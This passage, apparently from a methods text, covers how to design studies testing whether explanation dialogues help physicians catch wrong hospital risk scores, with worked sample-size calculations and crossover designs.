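| Time | Minutes per case, including any second opinion | Recommending a tool that nobody has time to use |
| Final decision | Whether the discharge plan is right, weighted by the harm of each kind of error | Assuming that finding a fault leads to better care |
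| Questions | A log of every question and answer | Crediting the dialogue when physicians hardly used it |
| Trust | A questionnaire before and after, separate from the other measures | Treating a more confident user as a better one |

These results can differ. A physician may discover that the program counted day visits but still decide that the patient is at high risk because she has nobody to look after her. The localisation succeeded, but the discharge plan doesn't change.

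Researchers can use the log to help explain why a dialogue worked or failed. If some physicians asked no questions of their own, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the researchers could compare what those physicians saw with what they needed to see, and might add a suggested question such as "Which admissions did you count?" To test whether asking more questions helps, they would need to assign the suggested questions at random, because careful physicians may ask more anyway.

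Trust should depend on how well the program performs, so the researchers could ask physicians to estimate how many of its scores were wrong, then compare the estimates with the actual number. They should also choose one main outcome and publish their analysis plan before they begin, because with seven measures and several groups, at least one comparison may look impressive by chance.

### How many experts does the test need?

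Suppose physicians catch 50% of wrong scores with the static page, and the hospital would adopt a dialogue that raised this to 65%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, using the usual two-sided 5% threshold. For independent judgements, the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Only judgements of wrong scores count towards the 167, because sound scores don't affect the catch rate.

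Judgements by the same physician are not independent, since a careful physician tends to be careful every time. If each physician judges eight wrong scores and the correlation between her judgements is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7.

That makes about 283 judgements, or 36 physicians per group. Comparing the dialogue with the static page takes 72 physicians, and adding a score-only group of the same size brings the total to 108. If one score in five is wrong, each physician has to review 40 cases to see eight errors. At five minutes a case, that takes more than three hours, so the hospital would probably need to spread the work over several sessions.

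Adding cases per physician reduces the number of physicians needed, but only up to a point. With 16 wrong scores each instead of eight, the test still needs 27 physicians per group. Even with unlimited cases, it would need 17, because extra cases add information only about the physicians already in the study. If the assumed correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the original design would need 65 physicians per group. A pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation and of the catch rate with the static page.

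The size of the expected improvement matters most. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take 82 physicians per group. Researchers who can recruit only ten should present their study as a pilot, because a non-significant result would be very weak evidence about whether the dialogue works.

### When experts are scarce

In a crossover design, each physician uses both the static page and the dialogue, and the researchers compare her results with one version to her results with the other. Her general level of care then affects both sides and largely cancels out. If every physician judges eight wrong scores with each version, and the correlation of 0.1 applies across both, the number needed is about

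167 × (1 − 0.1) / 8 ≈ 19.

Recruiting 20 physicians would allow half to start with each version. Using two separate groups would require 54 physicians in total, with each doing the same amount of work as in the 20-physician design. The difference in sample size is smaller if some physicians benefit from dialogue much more than others, because a small sample may then include too many or too few of those who benefit most.

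Physicians may learn something in the first half and use it in the second. Someone who discovers through the dialogue that the program counts day visits will look for day visits when she gets the static page. Haag excluded experiments in which participants used several kinds of support, partly because of such effects. Using different cases and different faults in each half reduces the problem, and randomising the order spreads out the effects of practice and tiredness. But neither measure stops physicians from carrying over a general lesson, such as always checking what the program has counted, and nor does a break of a few weeks.

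If such lessons seem likely, the researchers could have every physician begin with the score alone, then randomly assign each one to the static page or the dialogue. Each physician sees only one explanation, so she can't carry lessons from one to the other, and her first-stage results show how careful she was to begin with. This design needs more people than a crossover, but adjusting for the first-stage results can make it more precise than simply comparing two groups.

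Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest another way to recruit enough experts, which is to give them a simpler or partial version of the task. A physician who can't spare three hours might spend 30 minutes checking admission histories, without also planning each patient's discharge. The shorter task could show whether a dialogue helps her find the counting rule, but not whether she would think to look for it during a normal shift.

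Sometimes there are no more experts to recruit. The three analysts in the fraud studies were the partner organisation's only fraud specialists. With hundreds of payments per condition, a study can show fairly well how those three responded to explanations, which may be enough for the organisation to decide what to put on their screens. The results are weak evidence about analysts elsewhere, who may have different habits and deal with different kinds of fraud.
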